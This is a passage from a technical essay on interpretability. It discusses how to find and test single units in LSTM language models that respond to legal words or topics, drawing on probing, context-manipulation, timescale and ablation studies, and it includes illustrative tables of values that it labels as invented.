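Grammar can also make a unit appear to match a category. Suppose 30 percent of all words in a text are nouns, 80 percent of its legal words are nouns, and a unit fires on every noun and nothing else. Its AUROC for legal words is about 0.75, although it doesn't respond to legal meaning. This is a realistic concern because the single units that Qian and colleagues describe mostly respond to grammatical classes. Word frequency can cause the same problem, because many legal terms are rare and a unit may respond to rare words in general.

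Comparing each legal word with a non-legal word of the same part of speech and similar frequency addresses both problems. Among nouns alone, the noun unit's AUROC would fall to 0.5. Separating "verdict" from equally rare nouns about cookery or sport is a much harder test.

### A good probe can choose the wrong units

Even a probe that passes these tests may not identify the units the model relies on. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared three ways of ranking units in two multilingual transformers, M-BERT and XLM-R, using grammatical features such as tense and gender. The first used the weights of a linear probe, as Dalvi and colleagues had done. The second added the most useful unit at each step, using a Gaussian probe, which assumes that each unit's values follow a bell curve. The third, which they call Probeless, ranked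 units by how much their mean values differed between labels.

Each probe was then tested with the rankings from the other methods, as well as random and reversed ones. In some cases, the Gaussian probe did better with random units, or even with the units ranked least useful, than the linear probe did with the units it ranked highest. High accuracy in those cases came from the probe rather than the choice of units. Control tasks showed that the Gaussian probe was more prone to memorising words than the linear probe. This helped particularly with parts of speech, because a few function words make up much of the text.

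Antverg and Belinkov tested which units M-BERT used by moving the values of the top-ranked units towards the average for a different label, for example from singular to plural. A successful change altered the number of the predicted word but kept its dictionary form. For Spanish number in the last layer, modifying 80 units chosen by Probeless changed 40 percent of predictions in this way. The linear probe's ranking achieved 23 percent with 150 units, and the Gaussian probe's 16 percent with 140. Probeless was usually the worst of the three for probing accuracy but usually the best on this test. One exception was English tense, where the linear ranking changed slightly more predictions but needed more units.

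In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) found a similar gap for concepts outside grammar. They used average precision to find transformer units that responded to descriptions of five personality traits. For some traits, changing these units shifted a probe's answer to the intended trait in more than 80 percent of cases. The effect on the trait names the model generated was weaker and less consistent, even with 30 percent of the units changed.

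Neither experiment involved an LSTM, but a word-level LSTM could easily have the same gap. An informative unit in its top layer may have output weights close to zero for "court", "verdict" and other legal words. A probe would still rank that unit highly, even though the unit would do almost nothing to make those words more likely at the next step.

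## Changing the context to separate words, categories and topics

Most legal words in ordinary text occur in legal passages, so even a fully tagged corpus gives little evidence of whether a unit follows particular words, their meaning or the topic. Researchers can separate the three by putting legal and non-legal words into both legal and non-legal passages, and by using ambiguous words such as "court", "sentence" and "bar" in both their legal and non-legal senses.

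### Eight conditions for one unit

In the following version, the model reads several sentences of a trial report or a tennis report and then one of four test sentences. Each prediction is for the unit's value at the last word. The last column gives invented values for a unit that mixes all three kinds of response.

| Passage | Test sentence | Unit for the word "court" | Unit for the legal category | Unit for the legal topic | Invented mixed unit |
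|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial report | She had married a barrister | Low | High | High | 0.45 |
| Tennis report | She had married a barrister | Low | High | Low | 0.35 |
| Trial report | She took off her coat | Low | Low | High | 0.15 |
| Tennis report | She took off her coat | Low | Low | Low | 0.05 |
| Trial report | She took them to court | High | High | High | 0.65 |
| Tennis report | She took them to court | High | High | Low | 0.55 |
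| Trial report | She had slipped on a tennis court | High | Low | High | 0.35 |
| Tennis report | She had slipped on a tennis court | High | Low | Low | 0.25 |

Each ideal unit is high in four conditions, and no two kinds of unit are high in the same four. The effect of the topic on a real unit is its average value after the trial reports minus its average value after the tennis reports. Comparing legal with non-legal meanings gives the effect of the category, and comparing "court" with the other words gives the effect of the word. The design is balanced, so the other two effects cancel out in each comparison. For the invented unit, the effects are 0.30 for the category, 0.20 for the word and 0.10 for the topic.

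These averages can hide a unit that responds only to a combination of category and topic. Suppose a unit is at 0.8 for legal meanings in trial reports and at 0 in all other conditions. Its category and topic effects are both 0.40, the same as for a unit that adds 0.40 for each separately. The two units can be told apart by comparing individual conditions. At "barrister" in the tennis report, the first unit is at 0 and the second is at 0.40. An LSTM could produce the first kind because its input gate can depend on the earlier context and multiplies what the current word adds.

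The passages also need a long enough gap between the last legal word of the report and the end of the test sentence. If a category unit has a half-life of seven words, a researcher could mistake what remains of its response to "judge" for a response to the topic. After 28 words, only a sixteenth of the response to "judge" remains.

Testing "sentence" and "bar" can show whether a result for "court" extends to other words. A unit that follows the legal category should respond to a prison sentence but not a grammatical one, and to the bar as a profession but not as a place to drink. A unit for the word "court" should not respond to any of these four uses. The test requires training text that contains both senses of each word. "Court" probably seldom means a tennis court in the *Wall Street Journal* text of the Penn Treebank, so a model trained on it may fail to separate the senses only because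 it saw too few examples.

### Near-miss domains

Besides being about law, trial reports are more formal than tennis reports and mention more institutions and officials. A unit that separates the two could be responding to any of these differences, so the design also needs words and passages from domains close to law, such as government ("minister", "ballot") and business ("shareholder", "merger").

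Suppose the invented legal unit averages 0.60 for legal words, 0.55 for government words, 0.20 for business words and 0.05 for sports words. "Public institutions" would then describe it better than "law". Words such as "bill", "contract" and "party" belong to more than one of these domains and need separate treatment. A model trained on a business newspaper may not learn to separate law from business, because many of the court cases in the newspaper involve companies.

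### Word form against meaning

The closest published version of this design comes from transformers. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, took 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses, from a corpus in which people had marked the senses by hand. They paired sentences in four ways, with the same or a different word and the same or a different meaning, and measured how similar the neurons' values were at the word. They then compared the four average similarities:

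$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{S_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - S_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{S_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - S_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

A positive ratio means that sharing a word makes the neurons' values more alike than sharing a meaning does. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so meaning mattered more in later layers but never as much as the word. The average similarities had the same order in all nine models.

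Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for single neurons that separated the two senses of a word by more than two standard deviations. Fewer than 1 percent did so in any layer of GPT-2. The strict threshold lowers the count, but small samples could raise it. If neuron values followed a bell curve, about 1 percent of neurons with no preference would pass by chance with five sentences per sense, the minimum in the study, and almost none would with ten, which is close to the average. The experiment also didn't control for topic. Sentences about river banks and savings banks usually come from different kinds of passage, so a neuron that separates them may respond to the topic rather than the sense.

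Neuroscientists have run similar tests on people. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded 287 neurons from 13 patients who listened to sentences while awake during brain surgery. Of these neurons, 48 responded selectively to categories such as food or animals. Some patients also heard the same words in random order. In nine selective neurons, average selectivity fell from 0.34 in sentences to 0.19 in the random lists, on a scale where 1 means a neuron responds to only one category. Part of this fall may be a selection effect, because the researchers chose these neurons for their high selectivity in sentences.

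Jamali and colleagues also found that neurons' responses differed more between words that sound the same, such as "sun" and "son", than between words with similar meanings, such as "son" and "dad". A word-level LSTM already encodes "sun" and "son" as unrelated words, so an equivalent test needs a single spelling with two meanings.

Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019), in *Putting words in context*, ran a test of this kind on whole layers of a word-level LSTM rather than single neurons. They used sentences for which people had suggested substitutes for one word. For "show", the substitutes might be "program" and "series" in one sentence and "exhibition" in another. They trained one probe to reconstruct the word's own embedding from the hidden state and another to reconstruct the average embedding of the substitutes. The table gives the similarity between each reconstruction and its target, where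 1 is a perfect match.

| Hidden state | Word's own embedding | Average of its substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, after reading the word | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Third layer, after reading the word | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| First layer, before reading the word | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Third layer, before reading the word | 0.29 | 0.41 |

After the model read a word, the word's identity was easier to recover than its meaning in context. This could be partly because the embedding is a direct input, while a handful of suggested substitutes is only a rough measure of meaning. The errors still suggest that the model often represents a word's usual sense instead of the one meant in context. In "we needed other company than our own", the probe for substitutes returned words such as "firm" and "corporation". A unit that responds to legal words in such a model might therefore respond to "court" in a tennis report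 because the word usually has a legal meaning.

Before the word, by contrast, the substitutes were easier to recover. A unit's value just before "court" may therefore better show what the model predicts from the context, while its value at "court" may better show what the word adds. However, Aina and colleagues' model processed each sentence in both directions, so unlike an ordinary language model, it could use later words to determine a word's meaning.

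### How long single units keep earlier context

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, changed the context and measured the effect on individual units. They studied the second layer of the 650-unit Wikipedia model that Gulordava and colleagues had released. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* and split each one at a comma followed by "and". The second part has more than 25 words.
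2. Run each sentence through the model as written. Then run it again 30 times, each time replacing the first part with a random fragment of the novel.
3. At every word of the second part, average the absolute difference between a unit's values after the true and random contexts.
4. Fit a smooth curve to these differences and find how many words it takes to fall to half its starting value. This number is the unit's timescale.

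The second part is the same in every run, so any difference there must come from the earlier context. For example, the invented legal unit might be at 0.6 after "The judge rejected the appeal, and" but at 0.1 after a fragment about a harvest. If the difference of 0.5 fell to 0.25 after four more words, the timescale would be four words.

Chien and colleagues excluded 15 units, most of which showed either no initial difference or a difference that grew. Of the other 635, about 70 percent had timescales under 3 words and about 13 percent (some 80 units) had timescales over 7 words. A few still differed clearly after more than 20 words. A unit that Lakretz and colleagues had linked to sentence structure had a timescale of about 7 words, but the function of nearly all the other slow units is unknown.

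The timescales were much the same with 500 Wikipedia sentences (a correlation of 0.82) and when the split came at the fifteenth word (0.83). A smaller LSTM with 100 units per layer and a GRU also had only a few slow units. The GRU had fewer slow units after ten passes through the training text than after thirty, so they seem to form gradually.

These figures don't measure the timescales of topics. Most fragments of *Anna Karenina* have little to do with law, so a legal unit would be almost inactive after both the true and the random contexts, and its measured timescale would reflect small fluctuations in its value. Measuring how long the unit keeps a legal topic would require legal passages as one context and non-legal passages as the other.

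### Past the full stop

Chien and colleagues also took 100 pairs of consecutive sentences from the novel and replaced the first sentence of each pair. Most units had timescales near zero in this test, so the model seemed to discard nearly all its context at a full stop.

Gulordava and colleagues shuffled the sentences in the training text, which can explain this. Keeping a legal topic past the full stop would have made the model's predictions worse by raising the probability of legal words in an unrelated sentence. If a unit's activation in this model stays high through a court report, new legal words in each sentence are probably reactivating it. To check, a researcher could insert a sentence without legal words, such as "She took off her coat and sat down by the window", and see whether the activation stays high.

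The result may not hold for models trained on running text, which carry their hidden state from one stretch of text to the next. *Partially Shuffling the Training Data to Improve Language Models* (2019) points out that such models can learn links between sentences, even though error signals don't cross between stretches. A unit that holds a topic across sentences would be most likely to form in a model of this kind, but no one appears to have repeated the full-stop test on one.

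### Shuffled context

In another version of the experiment, Chien and colleagues shuffled the words of the true context instead of replacing them. Most units had similar timescales either way. The researchers conclude that what the units retain depends largely on which words occurred, and less on their order. But a timescale measures how quickly a difference fades, not its size. If a unit tracked only which words occurred, shuffling would change its value very little, and the timescale alone would not show this.

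A small group of units, almost all of them slow, had longer timescales when the context was replaced than when it was shuffled. Chien and colleagues think this suggests that these units need coherent text to retain context, and they propose studying their role in syntax. A unit that tracks a topic could behave the same way. Replacing a trial report with a harvest scene would change the unit's stored topic for a long time, but shuffling the report would keep all its legal words, so the effect might soon disappear. This group is therefore a good place to start looking for topical units.

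### Controller and integrator units

Chien and colleagues also examined the weights from each unit's hidden value to the input and forget gates of the other units. Units with longer timescales tended to have a larger number of unusually strong weights, although the correlation was only 0.31. The researchers used the name "controller" units for a tightly connected group of nine, most with medium or long timescales. They used "integrator" units for ten units with long timescales whose connections were close to the layer's average.

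Removing the controllers lowered the probability of the actual next word more than removing the same number of random units did. Removing the integrators lowered it less than removing random units overall, but slightly more at the last word of a sentence, where the most context has built up. This result would look the same whether integrators gathered evidence about the topic or grammatical information over the course of a sentence. The connection pattern is less general than the timescales, since the link between slow units and strong weights did not appear in the smaller LSTM or the GRU, and the GRU had no integrators.

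### What the whole model uses

Models trained on running text use context from far beyond the current sentence. Khandelwal and colleagues reported a range of about 200 words, averaged over two corpora. Perplexity rose by only 1 percent when the model saw just the last 150 words on the Penn Treebank or the last 250 on WikiText-2. Changing the word order within a 20-word stretch mattered only in the most recent 20 words, about the length of a sentence. Larger-scale order mattered up to 50 words back.

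The amount of useful context depended on the word to be predicted. Context more than 50 words back barely improved predictions of words that occurred at least 800 times in the training text, but context more than 200 words back still improved predictions of rarer words. Determiners such as "the" needed only about ten words of context. Removing all nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs more than five words back raised perplexity by about 65 percent, compared with 17 percent when the same number of random words were removed. Beyond 20 words back, only these content words had a sizeable effect.

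Another experiment bears directly on the difference between a word and a topic. Khandelwal and colleagues looked at words that had already occurred in the text and removed either their earlier occurrences or all the distant context:

| Where the word had occurred | Rise in perplexity without its earlier occurrences | Rise without any context beyond 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| Within the last 50 words | About 9% | About 3.5% |
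| Only further back | 2% | 12% |

If "verdict" last occurred 20 words ago, the model relies mostly on that occurrence to predict it again. If it last occurred 100 words ago, the model relies much more on the other distant words, which together indicate the topic. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that fast units follow particular words and slow units follow topics. The percentages may be too high, because the models had never trained on text with missing words.

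The loss of word order in distant context appears to be a limitation of LSTMs rather than a property of language. For transformers, *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) reports that shuffling distant context removed 84 percent of its usable information. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) finds that the influence of earlier words falls roughly in proportion to 1/distance, with no sudden drop. Words 20 to 200 places back therefore have about as much total influence as words 2 to 20 places back.

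### LSTMs with set timescales

Mahto and colleagues estimated each unit's timescale from its average forget gate. In an ordinary LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank in order, more than 90 percent of units had timescales under 10 words, and the longest was about 150. By their measure, a timescale of 10 words corresponds to a half-life of about 7. Chien and colleagues found something similar, with about 87 percent of units having timescales of 7 words or less. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but slow units seem to be rare even in a model that could benefit from remembering earlier sentences.

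Mahto and colleagues then built a model with more slow units. The bias of the forget gate, the constant $b_f$ in the LSTM equations, determines how much a unit keeps when it receives no input. To give a unit the timescale T, they fixed its bias at:

$$b_f = -\log\left(e^{1/T} - 1\right)$$

A timescale of 100 words corresponds to a forget gate bias of about 4.6 and a forget gate value of 0.99. In the first of three layers, half of the units had a timescale of 3 words and half had a timescale of 4. In the second layer, 80 percent of the 1,150 units had timescales under 20 words, and the rest had timescales ranging into the thousands. The third layer's timescales were learned during training.

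On the Penn Treebank, perplexity fell from 61.4 to 59.7. It improved by nearly 7 percent for words that occurred fewer than 100 times in the training text, but did not improve for words that occurred more than 10,000 times. The result on WikiText-2 was similar.

To find out which words depended on the slow units, Mahto and colleagues sorted the second layer by timescale and set 50 units at a time to zero. Predictions worsened most for rare words when units with timescales of 20 to 300 words were removed, and for the most common words when the fastest units, with timescales under one word, were removed. Many legal terms are rare, so they probably depend on slow units, but the same should be true of rare words from cooking or sport. To show that slow units carry the topic, a researcher would have to compare the same rare word in different passages. If removing the slow units made "plaintiff"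 harder to predict in trial reports but not in tennis reports, the topic would be a likely reason.

Slow units can be in different layers. Chien and colleagues found that the second layer of the Wikipedia model kept context longer than the first. In the ordinary LSTMs of Mahto and colleagues, the first layer kept information longer on the Penn Treebank, but the second kept it longer on WikiText-2. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that in Mamba, a newer recurrent design, units with long memory are concentrated in a few layers. A search for topical units should therefore cover every layer.

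### Which comparisons remain untested

No one appears to have run the full design on single units of a word-level LSTM. The published studies cover parts of it:

| Comparison | Closest test in a word-level LSTM | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence after different passages | Chien and colleagues, on single units | Passages with known topics, and a model trained on running text |
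| One ambiguous word in two senses | Aina and colleagues, on whole layers | Single units, a model that reads only from left to right, and the same topic for both senses |
| Different words from one category | Ming and colleagues, with average responses of single units | The same context for every word |
| Distant context with and without the topic | Khandelwal and colleagues, on the whole model's predictions | Single units |
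| Legal words against government and business words | None | The whole comparison |

The Wikipedia model would suit the word and category tests, which fit within one sentence. A model trained on whole WikiText-2 articles would be better for the topic test.

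## What happens when units are removed or changed

A unit that responds strongly to legal words may contribute nothing to the model's predictions, for example because other units cancel its effect. Researchers test whether the model uses a unit by changing the unit's activation. In ablation, they fix it at zero or another constant and measure which predictions get worse. In forced activation, they set it to a chosen value, often an extreme one, and check whether the predictions shift in the expected direction.

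A unit's response predicts its importance better in some networks than in others. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018) describes removing single cells from 128-unit LSTMs trained on non-language tasks. In the networks for carbon dioxide data and handwritten digits, removing the cells with the strongest responses tended to do the most damage. In the network for proteins, all cells mattered about equally.

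### Removing 1,300 units one at a time

The most detailed ablation study of a word-level LSTM concerns grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues used the two-layer Wikipedia model released by Gulordava and colleagues. In English, a verb agrees with its subject even when another noun comes between them, as in "the boys near the car greet the guy". They generated several types of sentence from short word lists, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They counted the model as correct when it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

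The researchers set each unit to zero, one at a time, and tested the model. Only two of the 1,300 units, when removed, consistently brought accuracy down to around chance in the hardest sentences, where the noun between the subject and the verb differs in number from the subject. Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy only for plural subjects, and removing unit 988 only for singular ones.

| Words before the verb | Unit removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
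|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 776 | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| The boys near the car kindly | 776 | 99.2% | 63.7% |
| The boys near the cars | 776 | 99.0% | 78.3% |
| The boy near the cars | 988 | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| The boy near the cars kindly | 988 | 91.2% | 54.0% |
| The boy, or the boys | Either | 100% | Little change |

The effect of removing a unit also depended on the test sentences. On sentences from real text, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent, but removing unit 988, the singular unit, made little difference. A test on natural text alone would have missed unit 988, and it could also miss a legal unit.

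### How the number units work

The gates of these two units explain why the model needs them. When the model reads a singular subject, the input gate of unit 988 opens and a large negative value enters the cell state. The forget gate then stays close to 1 and the input gate nearly closes, so a later noun such as "cars" barely changes the stored value. The output gate releases the value when the model predicts the verb. The unit has negative output weights to singular verb forms, so its negative value raises their scores. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

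A third unit, 1150, appears to control when the two number units update. Its cell state rises between the subject and the verb and drops sharply afterwards. It has unusually strong positive weights to the number units' forget gates and equally unusual negative weights to their input gates, so while it is active, they keep their stored values and take in little new input.

This account is convincing because the gates and output weights explain the damage from ablation. To explain a legal unit in the same way, researchers would have to show which words change its cell state, what maintains that state, and which words the unit's output makes more likely.

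### Similar units in Italian and French

Many properties of these units recur in other models. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked each model's units by the damage from removing each one alone, then removed up to ten of the top units together. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, removing two units reduced average accuracy to chance. Removing more units pushed accuracy below chance in every model, because the models then usually predicted the singular. The models seem to default to the singular when information about number is missing.

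In 19 of the 20 models, the most important unit had the same pattern of gate activity as the English number units. Seven of those units stored both singular and plural, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. Similar units can therefore form in separately trained LSTMs, at least for grammar.

The result was similar for grammatical gender. In the Italian models, removing three units lowered accuracy to 52–56 percent on sentences where a noun of the other gender came between the two words that had to agree. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, studied eight French models, each with two layers of 650 units. One of their test sentences is "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), where the adjective has to be feminine to match "robe", although the nearer noun, "sac", is masculine.

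Sukumaran and colleagues removed each unit in turn. Every model had one to five units whose removal clearly disrupted agreement. Accuracy fell by over 40 percent in some sentences that contained a noun of the other gender. In the model they describe in most detail, removing unit 870 disrupted agreement for plural nouns, and removing unit 1098 disrupted it for both singular and plural nouns.

The damage was much greater for feminine nouns than for masculine ones, which suggests that masculine is the default. Most text is not about law, so "not legal" could likewise be a default. If so, removing a legal unit would do most of its damage in legal passages.

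### Forcing units to chosen values

Zeroing units one at a time can miss combinations, and there are 844,350 possible pairs among 1,300 units. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, trained a procedure to choose both the units and their forced values. It replaces the hidden state h with:

$$\hat{h} = (1-m)\odot h + m\odot b$$

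The mask m is 1 for the chosen units and 0 for the rest, and b contains the forced values. The procedure is designed to make the model give the other form of the verb the higher probability while changing as few units as possible. It also penalizes changes to the model's other predictions.

De Cao and colleagues reversed the same English model's choice of verb form in 99.3 percent of sentences by forcing the values of an average of 3.3 units at every word. Their procedure selected units 776 and 988 again. It also selected units 79 and 498 in all 25 runs. These two are in the first layer, where removing single units had not revealed any number units. When the researchers changed the hidden state only at the subject, five units were enough to reverse the choice in 88.8 percent of sentences, and all the selected units were in the first layer. They suggest that these units start the memory and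 that other units or cell states then hold it.

They also switched the model's preference between "he" and "she" in sentences such as "The economist laughed because". When units were forced at every word, the switch worked in every test sentence and again took about three units. The choice of pronoun depends on what the model associates with a profession, so it is closer to word meaning than verb agreement is, though it is still a choice between two words.

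De Cao and colleagues conclude that the units have no other noticeable role. But the evidence comes from artificial sentences, and those for the number task used only 20 nouns and 15 verbs, so the same units could have other functions in ordinary text.

### Why law may be harder to localise

Grammatical number has only two values, and a single noun determines which one the verb needs. After "the boys near the car", the verb must agree with "boys" rather than the nearer noun "car", so the model has to keep the number of "boys" unchanged for several words. A single unit suits this task if its gates open and close at the right times.

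When the agreement task is easier, information about number is spread across more units. In the English model, Lakretz and colleagues could still read the subject's number from the other units until the next noun appeared. They identified ten second-layer units that follow the number of the most recent noun. Removing these ten impaired agreement in simple sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten units did.

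A legal topic is more like the easier case. Legal words recur throughout a trial report, so the model rarely depends on one early clue. Topic is also a matter of degree, and it slightly changes the probabilities of hundreds of words instead of deciding between two forms. Sajjad and colleagues note that open classes, such as legal vocabulary, tend to be spread over many units. The number and gender units show that training can concentrate information in a few units, but they are weak evidence that it does so for law.

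### The sentiment unit

The best-known unit that follows meaning rather than grammar comes from a byte-level model, which reads English roughly one character at a time. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They ran labelled reviews through the model and trained a classifier on its final cell state. A threshold on the value of a single unit correctly classified 92.30 percent of IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

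Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's hidden value at 1 or −1 at every step while the model generated text. The model produced favourable reviews when the value was 1 and unfavourable ones when it was −1, though some of the unfavourable reviews also contained praise. The researchers suggest that this praise could reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

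This experiment shows that the unit can influence the text, but not how much it normally contributes, because the values used, 1 and −1, are the limits of its range. The training data may explain why the unit formed, since sentiment affects word choice throughout a review. The closest legal equivalent would be a model trained on legal documents.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much a sentiment classifier needed the unit. They trained new classifiers with and without it:

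| Values available to the classifier | Accuracy on short film reviews (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 91.46% |
| All units except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 91.77% |

Removing the sentiment unit made almost no difference. On the short reviews, most of 1,000 random sets of 100 units did better than the sentiment unit alone. Other units therefore held much of the same information.

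However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input, so it was still active while the language model read the reviews and could have influenced the other 4,095 units. Testing whether the language model itself needs the unit would require fixing its value during reading and measuring next-byte loss. Neither paper reports this experiment, so the causal evidence for the best-known semantic unit in a recurrent language model comes from forced activation, not ablation.

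Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the final cell state depended heavily on the last words. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every short review cut the all-unit classifier's accuracy from 91.76 to 52.17 percent. When the classifier used cell states averaged over the whole review, accuracy was 89.13 percent even with the added word. Testing a legal unit at the end of a passage could be similarly misleading if the last sentence happened to mention a judge.

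### Units for labels in a trained classifier

Ablation can have selective effects on categories when the network learned those categories from labels. Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, trained an LSTM with 50 units to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They scored the sensitivity of unit i to label j as:

$$s_{i,j} = E(W_{i,j}h_i \mid \text{label } j) - E(W_{i,j}h_i \mid \text{other labels})$$

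Here $h_i$ is the unit's hidden value and $W_{i,j}$ is its output weight to the label. Each E is an average over either the words that received label j or all other words. Because the formula includes the output weight, a unit that responds strongly but has no direct effect on the label's score gets a sensitivity of zero.

Xin and colleagues then set units to zero cumulatively, starting with those most sensitive to one label. Accuracy on that label fell much faster than on the others, while overall accuracy changed little. Some units were sensitive to several labels. For example, unit 38 was among the ten most sensitive units both for the first word of a place name and for later words in an organisation's name, and removing it lowered accuracy on both.

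The result shows that removing a few units can hurt performance on one category much more than on others. But this network had a separate output for each category and was trained to tell them apart. A next-word model has no output for a category such as "legal", so its training does less to make units specialize by category.

### An ablation test for a legal unit

To show that a language model uses a legal unit to predict legal words, a researcher could take these steps:

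1. Choose the unit using one set of articles and keep a different set for the test.
2. Run the model on the test articles and record the loss at every word.
3. Run it again with the unit's hidden value fixed, for example at its average in non-legal text.
4. Calculate the rise in loss separately for legal words, words from nearby domains such as government and business, equally rare words from unrelated domains, and all other words.
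5. Repeat the test with other units from the same layer whose values have a similar average and spread.

The loss on a word depends on the unit's value just before the model reads that word. A unit that becomes active only at "court" can't help predict that occurrence of "court", although it may help predict the next legal word.

The following results are invented:

| Words to be predicted | Rise in loss without the legal unit, in nats | Perplexity multiplied by | Average rise without a similar unit, in nats |
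|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.02 |
| Government | 0.12 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| Business | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.02 |
| Equally rare words about sport and cookery | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| All others | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

A nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with the natural logarithm. A rise of 0.30 nats multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.30}$, or 1.35. If perplexity on legal words was 200, it becomes 270. The typical probability that the model gives to a legal word falls by 26 percent. If the unit's output weight to those words is 2.0, an average hidden value only 0.15 above the fixed value would explain this rise.

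In this example, the unit mostly helps predict legal words but also helps predict government words. Rarity alone does not explain the effect, because predictions for equally rare words from other domains hardly change. The researcher could test whether the effect depends on the topic by comparing the same legal words inside and outside trial reports.

Overall perplexity would be a poor measure. If legal words make up 1 percent of the text and no other word is affected, a rise of 0.30 nats in the loss on legal words raises the average loss by only 0.003 nats, which would increase an overall perplexity of 80 to 80.24.

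Removing other units for comparison shows how much damage any removal would do. In a transformer studied in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 5,228 neurons linked to grammatical categories changed the category of the predicted next word in 41.2 percent of cases on average, while disabling the same number of random neurons changed it in about 3.6 percent. The TX-Ray pruning experiments lacked such a comparison. A random unit may be nearly inactive, and removing it would then do little damage regardless of which category it follows. The comparison is therefore fairer when the other units are about as active as the ones being tested.

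### When other units hide the effect

A unit may be important even if removing it raises the loss only slightly, because other units may carry the same information. If sixteen units share the legal topic equally, as in the earlier dropout example, removing one of them barely changes the score of "court". Researchers can look for this redundancy by removing units in groups, as in the Italian study. They would then need to compare each group with random groups of the same size.

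The network may also adjust to the removal, an effect known as self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer of a transformer increased the effect of another, even though the model had been trained without dropout, which can encourage redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that self-repair occurs in several transformers but is incomplete and noisy.

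Self-repair can happen without a backup switching on. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute it to "counterweights", components that already oppose the signal before anyone removes it. They tested 81 components that the main signal could reach in four transformers, and 52 behaved this way. Suppose a legal unit adds 1.6 to the score of "court" and a counterweight subtracts half of that, leaving a net contribution of 0.8. Removing the legal unit also removes the counterweight's opposition, so the score falls by 0.8 rather than 1.6.

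In an LSTM, the timing of the ablation can help separate these effects. A top-layer unit's hidden value goes directly to the softmax and reaches other units in its layer only at the next word. If a researcher changes the value at a single word, other units can't change before the model's next prediction, so the immediate change in the loss measures the unit's direct effect. If the researcher fixes the unit throughout an article, the change in the loss also includes any later compensation or further damage.

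### When zero is not "off"

Ablation can exaggerate a unit's importance if it puts the network into a state it never normally reaches. A unit's activation might be 0.6 in ordinary text and 0.9 in legal text. Setting it to zero removes the legal signal, but also a constant that the rest of the network may depend on. Predictions could then get worse for all kinds of words.

Ahmad and colleagues measure an ablation as a "dose" on a scale set by two matched inputs. Applied to a legal unit, let a be its value after a legal passage, a′ its value after a matched non-legal passage, and v the value that replaces a:

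$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}$$

The dose λ is 1 if the unit's value stays unchanged, −1 if it takes the non-legal value, and 0 halfway between. If the invented legal unit is at 0.6 after a trial report and 0.1 after a tennis report, fixing it at zero gives a dose of −1.4, beyond the normal non-legal value. Fixing it at a corpus average of 0.12 gives −0.92, close to its value after the tennis report. In the transformers that Ahmad and colleagues studied, most components responded almost linearly to doses between 1 and −1, but the response levelled off at more extreme doses.

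Forcing a unit's activation can be similarly misleading. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) gives examples in which changing one neuron turned a Spanish translation from plural to singular. Pushing the value too far produced nonsense that was still singular. A legal unit forced to an extreme value could likewise fill a tennis report with legal words, even if it had little influence at its normal values. A fairer test would use the value the unit reaches in real reports of court trials and check that the text still makes sense.

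## Legal and topical units in transformer language models

Researchers have found single neurons in transformers that respond to legal text, but these are only partly comparable to LSTM neurons because the two architectures handle context very differently. A transformer uses attention to take a weighted average of information from earlier positions, rather than carrying a memory from one word to the next as an LSTM does. A feed-forward block then processes the result at each position. In most of this research, a neuron is one of the values inside that block, just after its activation function.

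A transformer recalculates each neuron's value at every position from the words that attention can reach, so a neuron that stays active throughout a trial report is not storing the topic. It has no forget gate and no half-life. In some transformers, including GPT-2, the activation function also cuts off most negative values, so one neuron can't represent law with strongly positive values and cookery with strongly negative ones, as a unit in an LSTM's hidden state could. Transformers usually process tokens, which can be pieces of words, so a list of legal tokens may include "utory" from "statutory".

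They also have far more neurons:

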